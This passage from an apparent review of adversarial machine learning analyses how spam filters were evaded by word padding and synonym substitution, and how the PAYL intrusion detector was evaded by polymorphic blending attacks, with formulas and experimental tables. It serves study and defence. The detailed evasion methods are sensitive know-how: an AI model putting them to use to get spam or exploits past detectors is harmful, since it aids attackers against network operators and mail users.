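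By August 2003, spammers were attaching random words and chunks of books or news articles to their messages. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that neither trick worked very well on his filter, which still caught over 99.7% of his spam. Most random words had never appeared in his mail, so the filter treated them as nearly neutral. The articles did not look like spam, but they did not look much like his usual mail either. This supports his objection, though the evidence comes only from the spam that happened to reach one person's inbox.

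In his 2002 article, however, Graham urged AOL and Microsoft to supply initial filters based on mail that all their users had classified, because he expected that the few people who reply to spam would not bother to train a filter. Lowd and Meek's results showed that his objection is much weaker for shared filters of this kind.

### One spam and two filters

Wittel and Wu tested whether padding worked on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They started with one very short spam, which offered to remove spyware and gave a link. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They trained CRM114 only on the messages from this set that it got wrong, as its documentation recommended.

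For each number of added words, they made 1,000 variants of the spam with different random words. One set drew its words from a dictionary and the other from a list of common English words with some spammy ones removed. SpamBayes labels messages as spam, legitimate or unsure, and it divided each thousand as follows.

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
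|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

The attack's success depends on whether spam labelled "unsure" counts as getting past the filter. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get a spam past SpamBayes, but at 50 words SpamBayes labelled 984 messages as unsure and none as legitimate. A user who reads unsure mail with their other mail would see all 984, while a user who sends it to a separate folder might see none.

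CRM114 let none of the padded messages through. Adding common words raised its median spam score, and the score rose further as Wittel and Wu added more. This padding would therefore not have helped even with a more lenient threshold.

This is evidence of type (a), one attack on several targets, and the two targets did not share the weakness. It doesn't bear directly on Graham's objection, because both filters used the same public mail and neither belonged to a particular user. All thousand variants came from one spam, so they show how much the result depends on which words are added, but not whether a longer message or one selling something else would have had the same result. Wittel and Wu called for a larger test with more filters.

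### Why CRM114 may have resisted

One possible reason is that CRM114 scores patterns of several words, and random common words form sequences that people seldom write. If "because" and "water" both occur often in legitimate mail, a filter that scores single words counts both in the spammer's favour. But "because water" may never have appeared in the mail used to train a filter that relies on sequences, so adding it wouldn't help the spammer. That would explain why padding didn't help, but not why it made the score worse. Wittel and Wu suggested that CRM114 had learned to treat some of the added sequences as signs of spam. This could have happened if some of the training spam contained strings of random words.

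An informal observation by Graham fits this explanation. When a spam got past his own filter, which scored single tokens, he passed it on to be tried on CRM114 and SpamProbe, which used multi-word patterns. Graham wrote that they always seemed able to catch it. This is a rough example of type (c), transfer from one target to another, because messages that had beaten one filter were then tried on others. The messages mostly failed to transfer. But Graham gave no counts, and the spammers had probably not written the messages specifically to beat his filter.

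The two filters were also trained differently. SpamBayes learned word counts from all 6,000 messages, whereas CRM114 learned only from its mistakes, so they could have formed different estimates for the same common word. Because Wittel and Wu changed the features, scoring and training procedure together, the experiment can't separate their effects. They recommended a test that controls for feature selection and learning algorithm.

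The test may have made SpamBayes look weaker than it was. Graham-Cumming reported a criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. The abbreviated spam that Wittel and Wu printed has only a sender and a subject line. A normal spam would have contained more tokens that indicate spam for the padding to outweigh. The sparse headers do not explain the difference between the filters, though, since CRM114 received the same messages and blocked them.

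Wittel and Wu also tested whether SpamBayes had failed because it had never seen the original spam. They added that message to the training data and repeated the test. The number of variants labelled legitimate fell from 943 to 735 with 100 common words added, but stayed at 1,000 with 200. The attack therefore needed slightly more words but still worked.

### Padding spam with real messages

A spammer can avoid unnatural sequences by adding text that a person wrote. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, tried this kind of attack on filters trained with far more mail than earlier studies had used. They combined about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones from many sources.

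*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) summarizes tests by Webb and colleagues on four filters: naive Bayes, SpamProbe, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin) and LogitBoost (which combines many simple classifiers). Each reached up to 98% accuracy on ordinary mail. Webb and colleagues then camouflaged spam by mixing it with portions of legitimate messages, sometimes with twice as much spam as legitimate text and sometimes with half as much. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 75%.

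The meaning of 50% depends on the test set. If it contained only camouflaged spam, half the messages got through. If half of it was legitimate mail that the filters still labelled correctly, nearly all the spam got through. Either way, the result is type (a) evidence that four quite different filters shared a weakness.

Graham had singled out SpamProbe for its multi-word patterns and reported a 99.9% filtering rate, but its accuracy fell to 75% or less under attack. Looking at word sequences therefore does not protect a filter against every kind of padding. It may protect against random words, as perhaps it did with CRM114, but fail against passages of real mail, whose word sequences are also natural. To settle this, someone would have to run both kinds of padding through the same multi-word filter.

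The size of the training set also matters for Graham's objection. In *Towards the Integration of Diverse Spam Filtering Techniques*, Pu, Webb and colleagues (2006) wrote that a Bayesian filter's training statistics cannot easily be reused or combined for different users. Yet Webb and colleagues had combined mail from many sources and obtained very accurate filters. The two claims are compatible because one set of weights can sort many people's mail well, even if filters trained separately for each person would have quite different weights. But a provider that can get 98% accuracy from a shared filter has little reason to build millions of personal ones.

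### One word list against several learning methods

Jorgensen and colleagues ran their own good word attack on a wider range of filters. They used 36,674 messages from a public collection compiled in 2006 for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). They divided the messages by date into 11 sets, trained each filter on one set and tested it on the next. Unlike Wittel and Wu, they kept the main headers, including the sender, recipient and subject.

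They chose the good words without consulting any filter. Like Lowd and Meek, they ranked words by frequency ratio and kept the top 1,000, but their legitimate text came from the real email in the collection rather than news or conversation.

The filters used only the 500 most informative features, so about nine in ten of the added words had no effect. Jorgensen and colleagues considered this realistic, since a spammer would not know which features a filter used. But the attacker had an unrealistic advantage because the word list came from the whole collection, including the messages used to train and test the filters. A real spammer would rarely have a word list that matched the target's legitimate mail so closely.

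Jorgensen and colleagues padded a random half of the test spam and measured recall, the share of all spam that the filter caught. They held precision at 0.9, so nine out of ten messages labelled as spam were spam. With 500 added words, recall fell from 0.984 to 0.500 for naive Bayes, from 0.984 to 0.531 for a support vector machine, and from 0.986 to 0.567 for logistic regression, the same type of model as Lowd and Meek's maxent filter.

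These averages combine padded and unpadded spam, and the filters did much worse on the padded half. If each filter still caught unpadded spam at its original rate, naive Bayes caught only about 2% of the padded spam, the support vector machine about 8% and logistic regression about 15%.

Naive Bayes also weakened the fastest. With 100 added words, the probability that it rated a random spam as more suspicious than a random legitimate message fell from 0.976 to 0.730, while the same probability for logistic regression fell from 0.981 to 0.883. Most of Lowd and Meek's frequency-ratio lists also worked better against naive Bayes, which computes its weights from nearly the same ratio.

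All three filters used the same training messages and features, so they differed only in their learning method. A fourth filter, based on data compression, also used different features. It builds one compression model from spam and another from legitimate mail, then labels a message according to which model compresses it better. It works with characters, so it doesn't assign weights to words.

The padding also worked on this filter, but its effect depended on how much of each message the filter read. By default, the filter read only the first 2,500 bytes, presumably to save time. This limit partly protected it by often cutting off the words added at the end. When Jorgensen and colleagues let the filter read 5,000 bytes of each unprocessed message, recall with 500 added words dropped to 0.702, and at 10,000 bytes to 0.627.

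These results are the broadest type (a) evidence from the period, because a single word list, compiled without reference to any model, damaged every ordinary filter in the test. They don't show whether the attack works across different users, since the word list, the training mail and the test mail all came from the same collection.

### Splitting messages into parts

The main purpose of the study by Jorgensen and colleagues was a defence. An ordinary filter lets good words in one part of a message make up for bad words in another. They instead divided each message into parts and trained a form of logistic regression that treats a message as spam if at least one part is spam:

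P(spam) = 1 − P(part 1 is legitimate) × P(part 2 is legitimate) × …

Suppose a sales pitch has a 0.95 probability of being spam and a block of padding has a 0.02 probability. The message then has a probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.98, or about 0.95. More padding could lower the 0.02 but would barely change the message's probability.

This works only if the filter can separate the pitch from the padding, and the researchers tried four ways to do so. The two simple ones are split-half, which cuts the message in the middle, and split-term, which sorts its words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups by their frequencies in the training mail. The other two, split-projection and split-subtraction, compare the message's word values with those of an average spam and an average legitimate message.

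| Filter | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Split-subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Split-projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |

Only split-term came close to stopping the attack. Split-half depends on where the spammer puts the good words. Its recall fell from 0.673 to 0.506 when the researchers scattered them through the message, three before and three after every six original words. Good words placed only at the end could also defeat it if there were enough of them to fill part of both halves.

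When the researchers removed the neutral and legitimate groups from split-term so that it ignored good words, the attack had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757. Good words help a filter recognise legitimate mail, and without them it has to let more spam through to keep the same precision. Webb's *Automatic identification and removal of low quality online information* proposed a compromise, giving spam features and legitimate features disproportionate weights.

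Jorgensen and colleagues also gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the training mail and the 500 features, and added every good word among those features to every spam. Recall fell below 0.06 for all three ordinary filters and to 0.743 for split-term. They concluded that this attack defeated even split-term for practical purposes, partly because its precision had also fallen.

Retraining helped, as it had for Lowd and Meek. Adding 10 good words to half of the training spam made almost every filter more resistant. With 30, adding good words to a test message began to make the filter more likely to catch it. But the good words added to the training and test messages came from the same list of 1,000. Jorgensen and colleagues warned that retraining would work only against spammers who used the same good words as before.

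### Replacing bad words

Graham had always thought spammers would do better to use fewer bad words. In 2003 he said the only strategy likely to succeed was to rewrite the spam in less spammy language, but he thought this would take too much work. Spamming software could insert random words, he wrote, but "it would take AI" to rewrite the text.

Four years later, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated a crude version with a thesaurus. Their program replaced suspicious words with synonyms that had lower spam probabilities. They wanted to avoid adding words because some filters could already detect blocks of padding.

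They recognised that this would work only if the filters of different users gave similar probabilities to similar words. A common formula for the spam probability of a word is

P(word) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose two people receive the same spam, and "mortgage" occurs in 10% of it. If the word occurs in 0.1% of the first person's legitimate mail, its probability is 0.99. If the second person sells houses and sees it in 10% of their legitimate mail, the probability is 0.50. Identical spam can therefore produce very different probabilities.

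Karlberger and colleagues argued that users receive much the same spam, because spammers send each message to as many people as possible, and that many filters serve more than one person. They measured how spam changed over time, using three archives from 2006 with over 500,000 messages in total. For each archive, they listed the 100 most frequent tokens in each month. On average, 79% to 81% of one month's list also appeared in another month's list from the same archive, and about 94% appeared among the other month's top 200. The least similar pair of months shared 63% of their top 100 tokens.

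This shows that spam vocabulary changed slowly, so a spammer's knowledge of bad words would stay useful for some months. It does not show that users' filters agreed, because the researchers did not compare one user's filter with another's and did not include legitimate mail, the h in the formula, in the measurement. Some of the overlap may also be trivial, since words such as "the" and "and" are among the most frequent in almost any English text.

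Still, substitution depends less than padding on users' filters scoring words alike. Padding needs words that the recipient's filter rates as clearly good, while a substituted word only has to be less bad than the original. A synonym that hardly ever occurs in either spam or legitimate mail will be close to neutral for almost everyone, so Graham's point about friends and colleagues does not apply to it. The spammer mainly needs to know which words are bad, and many filters learn the same bad words from widely distributed spam.

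### From SpamAssassin to DSPAM and Gmail

The researchers obtained their word probabilities from the Bayesian filter in SpamAssassin, which also has many other components. They trained the filter on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 legitimate messages from public archives. The program determined the part of speech of each word above a chosen spam probability and looked the word up in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. It also considered more general terms, such as "motor vehicle" for "car". A separate tool tried to identify the intended meaning, so that the program would not replace "car" with "cabin" in a car advertisement. The program then chose either the synonym with the lowest spam probability or a random one.

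Karlberger and colleagues applied this to 100 spam messages from May 2007, after removing all headers except the subject line. They tested the messages on SpamAssassin, DSPAM (another open-source filter) and a new Gmail account. The table shows how many messages each filter failed to recognise as spam.

| Treatment | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution | 25 | 25 | 15 |
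| Words above 80%, lowest synonym | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Words above 60%, lowest synonym | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Words above 60%, random synonym | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| Words above 60%, lowest synonym, some letters swapped | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The first row counts messages that got through without any substitution, perhaps partly because they had lost their headers. In the most effective version, the net gain over this baseline was 7 messages for SpamAssassin, 31 for DSPAM and 8 for Gmail, or about 9%, 41% and 9% of the messages that each filter had originally caught. The small gain on Gmail is uncertain, because the totals do not show whether some messages that originally passed were blocked after substitution.

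Random synonyms did about as well as the ones SpamAssassin rated lowest, so most of the benefit seems to have come from removing bad words rather than from the exact probabilities of their replacements. Swapping letters, such as "1" for "i", added at most three messages. Graham had already found that his filter gave "V1agra" a higher spam probability (0.9998) than "Viagra" (0.9848).

SpamAssassin resisted the attack mainly because it did not rely on words alone. Its Bayesian component contributed between −2.599 and 3.5 points, too few to reach the threshold of 5 on their own. Substitution reduced the share of messages with the maximum 3.5 points from 30% to 2%, and raised the share with the minimum from 10% to 25%. But SpamAssassin also checked links against lists of known spam sites, and in some cases a single link added more than 10 points, enough to keep the total above 7 even with the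 lowest Bayesian score.

Pu and colleagues had proposed filtering by links because spammers can disguise their wording but usually need a working link to make money. Karlberger and colleagues replied, in effect, that spammers could change their web addresses frequently and use substitution as one part of a larger attack.

The altered text was often awkward. The program changed "weight loss results" to "weight passing results" and sometimes replaced "go" with "locomote". At the 60% setting, it tried to replace an average of 36 words per message and found no synonym for 23% of them. Choosing replacements at random could produce an average of 992 versions of each message, which would make it harder for a filter to learn the replacements. The researchers suggested that a person could pick out the versions that read well.

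The DSPAM and Gmail results are evidence of type (b), transfer from a surrogate to the target. The program used SpamAssassin's word probabilities to choose its changes, which then helped against other filters. This goes further than the padding experiments, in which nobody consulted a model before choosing the words. It differs slightly from the transfer that Papernot and colleagues later measured, because the program lowered the probabilities of individual words without checking that each message had got past SpamAssassin, and most had not. DSPAM let through more of the altered messages than SpamAssassin did because DSPAM relied more heavily on its Bayesian analysis.

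The attack had a clearer effect on DSPAM, but Gmail was a more demanding test. Karlberger and colleagues do not say what mail they used to train DSPAM. If it was the same mail that trained SpamAssassin, the two Bayesian filters may have had very similar word probabilities. Google had built and trained Gmail's filter independently, and the researchers could see only where each message ended up. However, the Gmail account was new, so its owner had not yet taught the filter anything about friends, family or work. To test Graham's objection directly, the researchers would have had to send the same altered messages to several people whose filters had learned from their own mail.

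## How did polymorphic blending attacks evade a detector they could only estimate?

In 2007, Karlberger and colleagues used one spam filter's word probabilities to get messages past other filters. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) had used a similar approach against PAYL, the anomaly detector that compares byte frequencies. Fogla and colleagues estimated PAYL's normal profile from captured traffic, then re-encoded and padded an attack until its byte frequencies matched the estimate.

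A polymorphic attack evades signature detectors by changing its bytes every time the attacker sends it. But the changed bytes often look random, which is unusual in web requests, so an anomaly detector can still catch the attack. A polymorphic blending attack is meant to evade both kinds of detector.

### Earlier attempts to look normal

The same idea appeared earlier in work on detectors that monitor programs instead of network packets. One such detector, pH, learned which short runs of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) occurred during normal operation, and treated unfamiliar runs as signs of an attack. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, hid malicious calls among harmless ones, such as opening a file and immediately closing it, so that the program produced only runs that pH had learned. They argued that nearly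 every system call could serve as harmless filler, and modified an existing attack so that pH didn't detect it.

Wagner and Soto also explained how an attacker could estimate the detector's database. The same program behaves similarly on similar machines, so the attacker could examine the databases of several and keep only the behaviour common to all of them. This estimate would omit some runs that the target accepts, but the attacker could do without those as long as enough familiar runs remained. By contrast, if the attacker estimates a byte's frequency either too high or too low, matching that estimate increases the packet's distance from the real profile.

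CLET, a free tool released in 2003, was an early attempt to match byte frequencies. It encoded an attack and then added bytes in a separate part of the packet to bring the overall frequencies closer to normal. But CLET did not choose the encoding to suit normal traffic, so the encoded attack could contain many byte values that rarely or never appear in normal packets. The added bytes made those values a smaller share of the packet but could not remove them.

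*Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, a technical report by Kolesnikov and Lee that Fogla and colleagues date to 2004, describes a worm that has infected one computer on a network and can watch the traffic there. The worm replaces its own byte values with values from normal traffic, then adds padding. Kolesnikov and Lee trained the detector PAYL on several days of traffic from their college's network at Georgia Tech and sent it two versions of the worm. PAYL raised an alert for the version blended to match a made-up profile, but not for the version blended to match the first 1,000 web requests captured on the same network.

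This comparison suggests that the attacker needed a reasonably accurate estimate. It doesn't show how accurate, because Kolesnikov and Lee neither gave the two worms' scores nor described the made-up profile. Their evidence about other detectors was weaker than their abstract implied. They wrote in the abstract that they had tested three anomaly detectors, but they examined one only in theory because they could not obtain the software. They also had to modify another, NETAD, to read whole packets, since the original read only the first 48 bytes and would have missed even the unblended attack.

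### How PAYL scored a packet

In 2004, Wang and Stolfo, in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, introduced PAYL. It examines a packet's payload, which is the content that follows the addressing information. Web requests differ from email, and long payloads differ from short ones, so PAYL keeps a separate profile for each service and payload length. To score a new packet, it adds up the deviations of all 256 possible byte values from the matching profile:

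score = Σᵢ |xᵢ − mᵢ| / (σᵢ + α)

Here xᵢ is the share of the packet's bytes that have value i, and mᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that share across normal packets. The small constant α prevents division by zero.

Suppose the letter "e" makes up 8% of a normal packet on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If "e" makes up 10% of a new packet, the letter adds about 2 to the packet's score. If the standard deviation were 4 points, "e" would add only about 0.5, because normal packets often differ from the average by that much. Wang and Stolfo explained that a threshold of 256 allows each of the 256 byte values to differ from its average by one standard deviation.

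The formula in the paper by Fogla and colleagues is missing its absolute value signs. This must be a misprint, because without them a shortage of one byte could cancel out an excess of another, and a packet with very abnormal byte frequencies could score near zero.

The constant α matters most for byte values that never occurred in training, because their average frequency and standard deviation are both zero. Wang and Stolfo set α to 0.001 in their experiments, so an unfamiliar value added 1,000 times its share of the packet to the packet's score. An attacker who replaced enough unfamiliar bytes to cut their share from half of the packet to 1% would reduce their contribution to the score from 500 to 10, even before matching any frequencies.

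PAYL had done well against attacks that did not try to imitate normal traffic. In a standard 1999 test dataset, it detected 57 of 97 attacks with a false positive rate below 1% for each service. Wang and Stolfo also expected it to resist imitation, because an attacker would not know the byte frequencies of normal traffic to the victim, would have to eavesdrop for a long time to learn them, and would then have to work out how to pad the attack.

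### What the attacker knew

In Fogla and colleagues' scenario, the attacker can eavesdrop because they already control a computer on another network that regularly communicates with the victim. The attacker knows that PAYL protects the victim and how PAYL learns and scores traffic, but doesn't have its stored profile or exact threshold.

The attacker captures normal traffic to the victim and computes the artificial profile with PAYL's own learning procedure. The attacker can judge how close the match must be by estimating the threshold from the error rates that network operators usually accept.

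Fogla and colleagues argued that a defender can't rely on keeping the choice of detector secret, since an attacker might learn it through purchase records, network probes or trial and error. They also noted that if the network makes it hard to capture other computers' traffic, an attacker who knows what service the victim runs can generate normal requests and learn from those.

In theory, an attacker needs only one captured normal packet to evade PAYL. If an attack packet has the same length and byte frequencies as the normal packet, PAYL gives both the same score, since it ignores the order of the bytes. The attack then gets through unless the normal packet would itself have caused a false alarm. In practice, an exact match is difficult, and a single packet may be so unusual that a small mismatch would trigger an alarm, so an average over several packets is a safer target.

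### Substitution and padding

The attacker first replaces each byte value in the attack with one that occurs in normal traffic. The replacement must be reversible so that the victim's computer can recover the original attack. A simple method is to rank the byte values in the attack and in normal traffic by frequency, then replace each attack value with the normal value of the same rank. If normal traffic has more distinct values than the attack, an attack value can have several replacements.

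Substitution rarely matches the byte frequencies of normal traffic exactly, so the attacker then adds padding. The attacker can add bytes but not remove any, so if a byte value is too common after substitution, the packet has to grow until the existing copies of it make up only their normal share.

The overuse of a byte is g(x) / f(x), and δ is the largest overuse of any byte. The shortest packet that matches normal traffic exactly has length δL, and the number of copies of x to add is

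padding(x) = L × [δ f(x) − g(x)]

For the most overused byte this is zero. Fogla and colleagues proved that no shorter padding gives an exact match.

They illustrated substitution with an eight-byte attack containing four copies of p and four of q. Normal traffic contains only a (30%), b (40%) and c (30%). Their method first replaces p with b and q with a. Half of the attack would then be a, compared with 30% of normal traffic, so a would be even more overused than b. The method therefore also assigns the remaining value, c, to q, and each q becomes a or c with equal probability. The result has two copies of a, four of b and two of c. The padding rule gives the rest of the table.

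| Byte | Normal share | Copies after substitution | Share after substitution | Overuse | Padding | Final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 0.4 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0 | 4 |
| c | 0.3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1 | 3 |

The largest overuse is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so the packet must grow from 8 bytes to 10. Adding one a and one c gives exactly the normal frequencies.

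A worse substitution would need much more padding. If every q became a, the attack would have four a's, four b's and no c's. The overuse of a would be 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67, so the packet would need at least 13.3 bytes. Shares of 30%, 40% and 30% are possible only when the length is a multiple of 10, so an exact match would take 20 bytes.

Real attacks also contain bytes that the attacker cannot substitute, including those that trigger the flaw in the victim's software and those that reverse the substitution. Fogla and colleagues subtracted the frequencies of these bytes from the normal frequencies, then matched the rest of the packet to what remained. Because PAYL has a different profile for each payload length, the attacker also has to choose the packet's final length before matching its bytes to a profile.

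### A perfect match to an imperfect estimate

The padding rule matches the packet to the attacker's estimate, which will differ somewhat from PAYL's profile. In the following invented case, the attacker uses the ten-byte packet from the example, but the target has learned slightly different averages. Every byte has a standard deviation of 0.02 in both profiles, and α is small enough to ignore.

| | a | b | c | Score on estimate | Score on target |
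|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's estimate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | | |
| Target's profile | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 | | |
| Attack before padding | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 10 | 10 |
| Attack after padding | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 2 |

The padded packet scores 0 on the attacker's profile and 2 on the target's, because a and c each differ from the true average by one standard deviation. With a threshold of 3, the target would block the attack before padding and accept it afterwards. An imperfect estimate is enough for the attacker because the threshold has to allow for normal variation between packets.

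If the target's traffic were more regular, the attacker's estimate of it would have to be more accurate. With standard deviations of 0.01, the target would give the padded packet a score of 4 and block it. The attacker could not predict this from the packet's score of 0 on their own profile.

### How much traffic the attacker needed

Fogla and colleagues collected about 15 days of web traffic coming into their department's network in November 2004 and checked it for known attacks with several intrusion detectors. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, which had almost 4.4 million packets. The attacker could learn only from the last day of traffic.

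"Polymorphic Blending Attacks" tested two versions of PAYL, one using single bytes (1-grams) and the other using pairs of adjacent bytes (2-grams). It used three payload lengths that were common in the traffic and large enough to carry the attack in a few packets.

| Payload length | Packets that trained PAYL | Packets available to attacker | Packets used, 1-gram | Packets used, 2-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
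| 418 bytes | 16,490 | 2,168 | 8 | 20 |
| 730 bytes | 540 | 82 | 8 | 18 |
| 1,460 bytes | 1,781 | 249 | 14 | 40 |

The attacker stopped learning when the artificial profile had almost stopped changing. After every two packets, the attacker added up the absolute changes in all the average frequencies, and stopped if the total was below 0.05.

This rule becomes easier to satisfy as packets accumulate, because each new pair of packets has less effect on the average. If the profile is a simple average, the seventh and eighth packets together count for a quarter of it. The attacker stops if the two packets' combined frequencies differ from the earlier average by a total of less than 0.2. By the fortieth packet, the attacker stops even if the total difference is almost 1.0, half the largest possible. The small numbers in the table therefore show when the estimate became stable, but it may not have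 been accurate by then.

Fogla and colleagues measured accuracy separately by scoring the artificial profile on PAYL's real profile, as if it were a packet. The score generally fell as the attacker used more packets. With up to 50 packets, it stayed below 45 for 1-grams and below 400 for 2-grams. The 1-gram scores were below even the strictest threshold in their later tests, about 61. At least on this network, the result contradicts Wang and Stolfo's expectation that an attacker would have to eavesdrop for a long time.

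The attacker in the experiment had better traffic to learn from than the one in the scenario, who sees requests from one computer or network to the victim. The experiment's attacker learned from a sample of all the web traffic entering the department, and PAYL had learned from the same mixture of senders. Requests from a single computer might have given a less accurate estimate.

The attacker's traffic was also recent. Fogla and colleagues checked their results by giving the attacker a randomly chosen day and training PAYL on the other 14, but all 15 days came from the same period. Web traffic can change more over longer periods. When Wang and Stolfo trained PAYL on traffic to a Columbia University web server in August 2003, it flagged 0.0084% of the August packets but 1.3% of those from September. The increase was at least partly due to people uploading PDF files during the student application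 season. An attacker's month-old estimate might also fail to match current traffic.

### Comparing the blended attack with CLET

Fogla and colleagues used one attack, which exploited a known flaw in Windows Media Services. Its main part was 558 bytes long and contained 109 different byte values. Normal packets in the attacker's day of traffic contained only 86 to 89 different values at each packet length, too few to give every attack value its own normal replacement. The researchers therefore replaced the rarest attack values with values absent from normal traffic, accepting a somewhat higher anomaly score.

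The researchers first sent PAYL many versions of the attack that CLET had generated, with padding based on the same day's traffic. An attack could consist of several packets and evaded PAYL only if every packet did, so its score was that of its highest-scoring packet. The table compares the lowest score of any CLET attack with the thresholds that would flag 0.01% or 10% of normal packets.

| Payload length and version | Lowest CLET score | Threshold at 0.01% false positives | Threshold at 10% false positives |
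|---|---|---|---|
| 418 bytes, 1-gram | 872 | 166.8 | 61.07 |
| 418 bytes, 2-gram | 1,399 | 582.6 | 373.4 |
| 730 bytes, 1-gram | 652 | 244.5 | 63.70 |
| 730 bytes, 2-gram | 1,313 | 805.0 | 467.6 |
| 1,460 bytes, 1-gram | 355 | 243.4 | 74.50 |
| 1,460 bytes, 2-gram | 977 | 935.0 | 447.7 |

PAYL would have caught every CLET attack at any of these thresholds. The blended attacks scored much lower. As in the invented case, they scored higher on PAYL's profile than on the attacker's, but still below 250 for 1-grams and 900 for 2-grams. Fogla and colleagues pointed out that these scores were below the thresholds needed to catch the CLET attacks.

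That comparison favors the attacker because the lowest CLET score is a very high threshold. An operator who could tolerate one false alarm in 10,000 packets would set a lower threshold in all six cases. A better test is whether the blended attack can get past thresholds an operator might choose.

### How many packets the attack needed

The attacker can lower the score by dividing the attack among more packets. A single packet of 1,460 bytes has to carry all 558 bytes of the attack's main part, which take up 38% of the payload. If the attacker uses five packets of 730 bytes, each carries about 112 of those bytes, or 15% of its payload, which leaves more room for padding.

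Fogla and colleagues tried two ways of replacing the attack's bytes to match the profile. Global substitution used the same set of replacements for all the packets, while local substitution used a separate set for each packet. Local substitution could match the profile more closely, but it took up space because every packet had to include a table for reversing its replacements. A single packet probably also contained fewer different byte values than the whole attack, which made good replacements easier to find.

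The next table gives the number of packets needed at each false positive rate, first with local and then with global substitution. Fogla and colleagues do not explain the dashes, which probably mean that none of the packet counts they tried was enough.

| False positive rate | 418 bytes, 1-gram | 418 bytes, 2-gram | 730 bytes, 1-gram | 730 bytes, 2-gram | 1,460 bytes, 1-gram | 1,460 bytes, 2-gram |
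|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / – | – / 12 | 5 / 7 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 15 | 22 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 7 | 7 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

At every setting, at least one version of the attack got through. A stricter threshold made the attacker use more packets, especially short ones, but would also have produced many more false alarms. The department received about 311,000 packets a day. If the false positive rate were the same for all payload lengths, a rate of 10% would mean about 31,000 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.1% about 311. At 0.1%, the attacker needed only one packet of 1,460 bytes.

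The extra packets were little burden for this attacker, because the flaw required about 10,000 bytes of data whether or not the attacker tried to blend in. Even the 22 short packets in the table total only 9,196 bytes. When the blended packets fell short of the required amount, the researchers made up the difference with normal packets. An attack that would normally fit in one short packet might grow many times larger if blended, and its size could then make it detectable.

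Local substitution was usually better, but not for 2-grams in 418-byte packets. In those packets, the table for reversing the substitution could introduce unfamiliar byte pairs, and it took up so much space that little was left for padding to dilute them.

### Why byte pairs helped so little

Counting pairs gives PAYL some information about the order of bytes, which should make imitation harder. In the eight-byte example, the original attack was qpqppqpq, which contains the pairs qp, pq and pp. Replacing every p with b turns pp into bb. If bb never occurs in normal traffic, the substitution has created an abnormal pair, even though b is the most common normal byte.

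The attacker wants a substitution that turns every pair in the attack into a normal one. Fogla and colleagues proved that finding such a substitution is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also showed that an attacker could avoid abnormal pairs by encoding each piece of the attack as a longer run of bytes, but this could make the attack very large.

The experiment used a quick approximate method instead. It matched the most common byte pairs in the attack with the most common normal pairs, as long as each new match was consistent with the earlier ones. It padded the packet one byte at a time, each time choosing the byte that formed the pair the packet lacked most. The resulting packet could still contain some abnormal pairs.

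This was enough because the 2-gram thresholds were also higher. The blended attacks scored higher on pairs than on single bytes, but so did normal packets. One reason may be that there are 65,536 possible pairs, and normal traffic kept producing new ones after millions of packets. A threshold high enough to allow new pairs in normal traffic will also allow some in an attack.

Fogla and colleagues concluded that the 2-gram version was only marginally better at detecting attacks and needed far more storage. Even that small advantage is hard to see in their packet counts. If the attacker uses whichever kind of substitution needs fewer packets, evading the 2-gram version takes more packets than evading the 1-gram version in three of the 12 comparisons, fewer in four, and the same number in five.

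### What kind of transfer this was

The experiment is evidence of type (b), transfer from a surrogate to the target, because the attacker built the blended packets using the artificial profile, and those packets then evaded a detector with a different profile. Both versions of PAYL detected the original attack, so the blending caused the evasion.

The surrogate and the target used the same algorithm and features, with separate samples of traffic from one network, so they differed less than the two spam filters in some earlier experiments. The experiment therefore tests whether an attack can survive a change in training data, which Papernot and colleagues later tested with logistic regression models. Fogla and colleagues reported scores on both profiles, so readers could see how much less closely the attack matched the real detector's profile than the surrogate's. Karlberger and colleagues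 had no such scores for Gmail.

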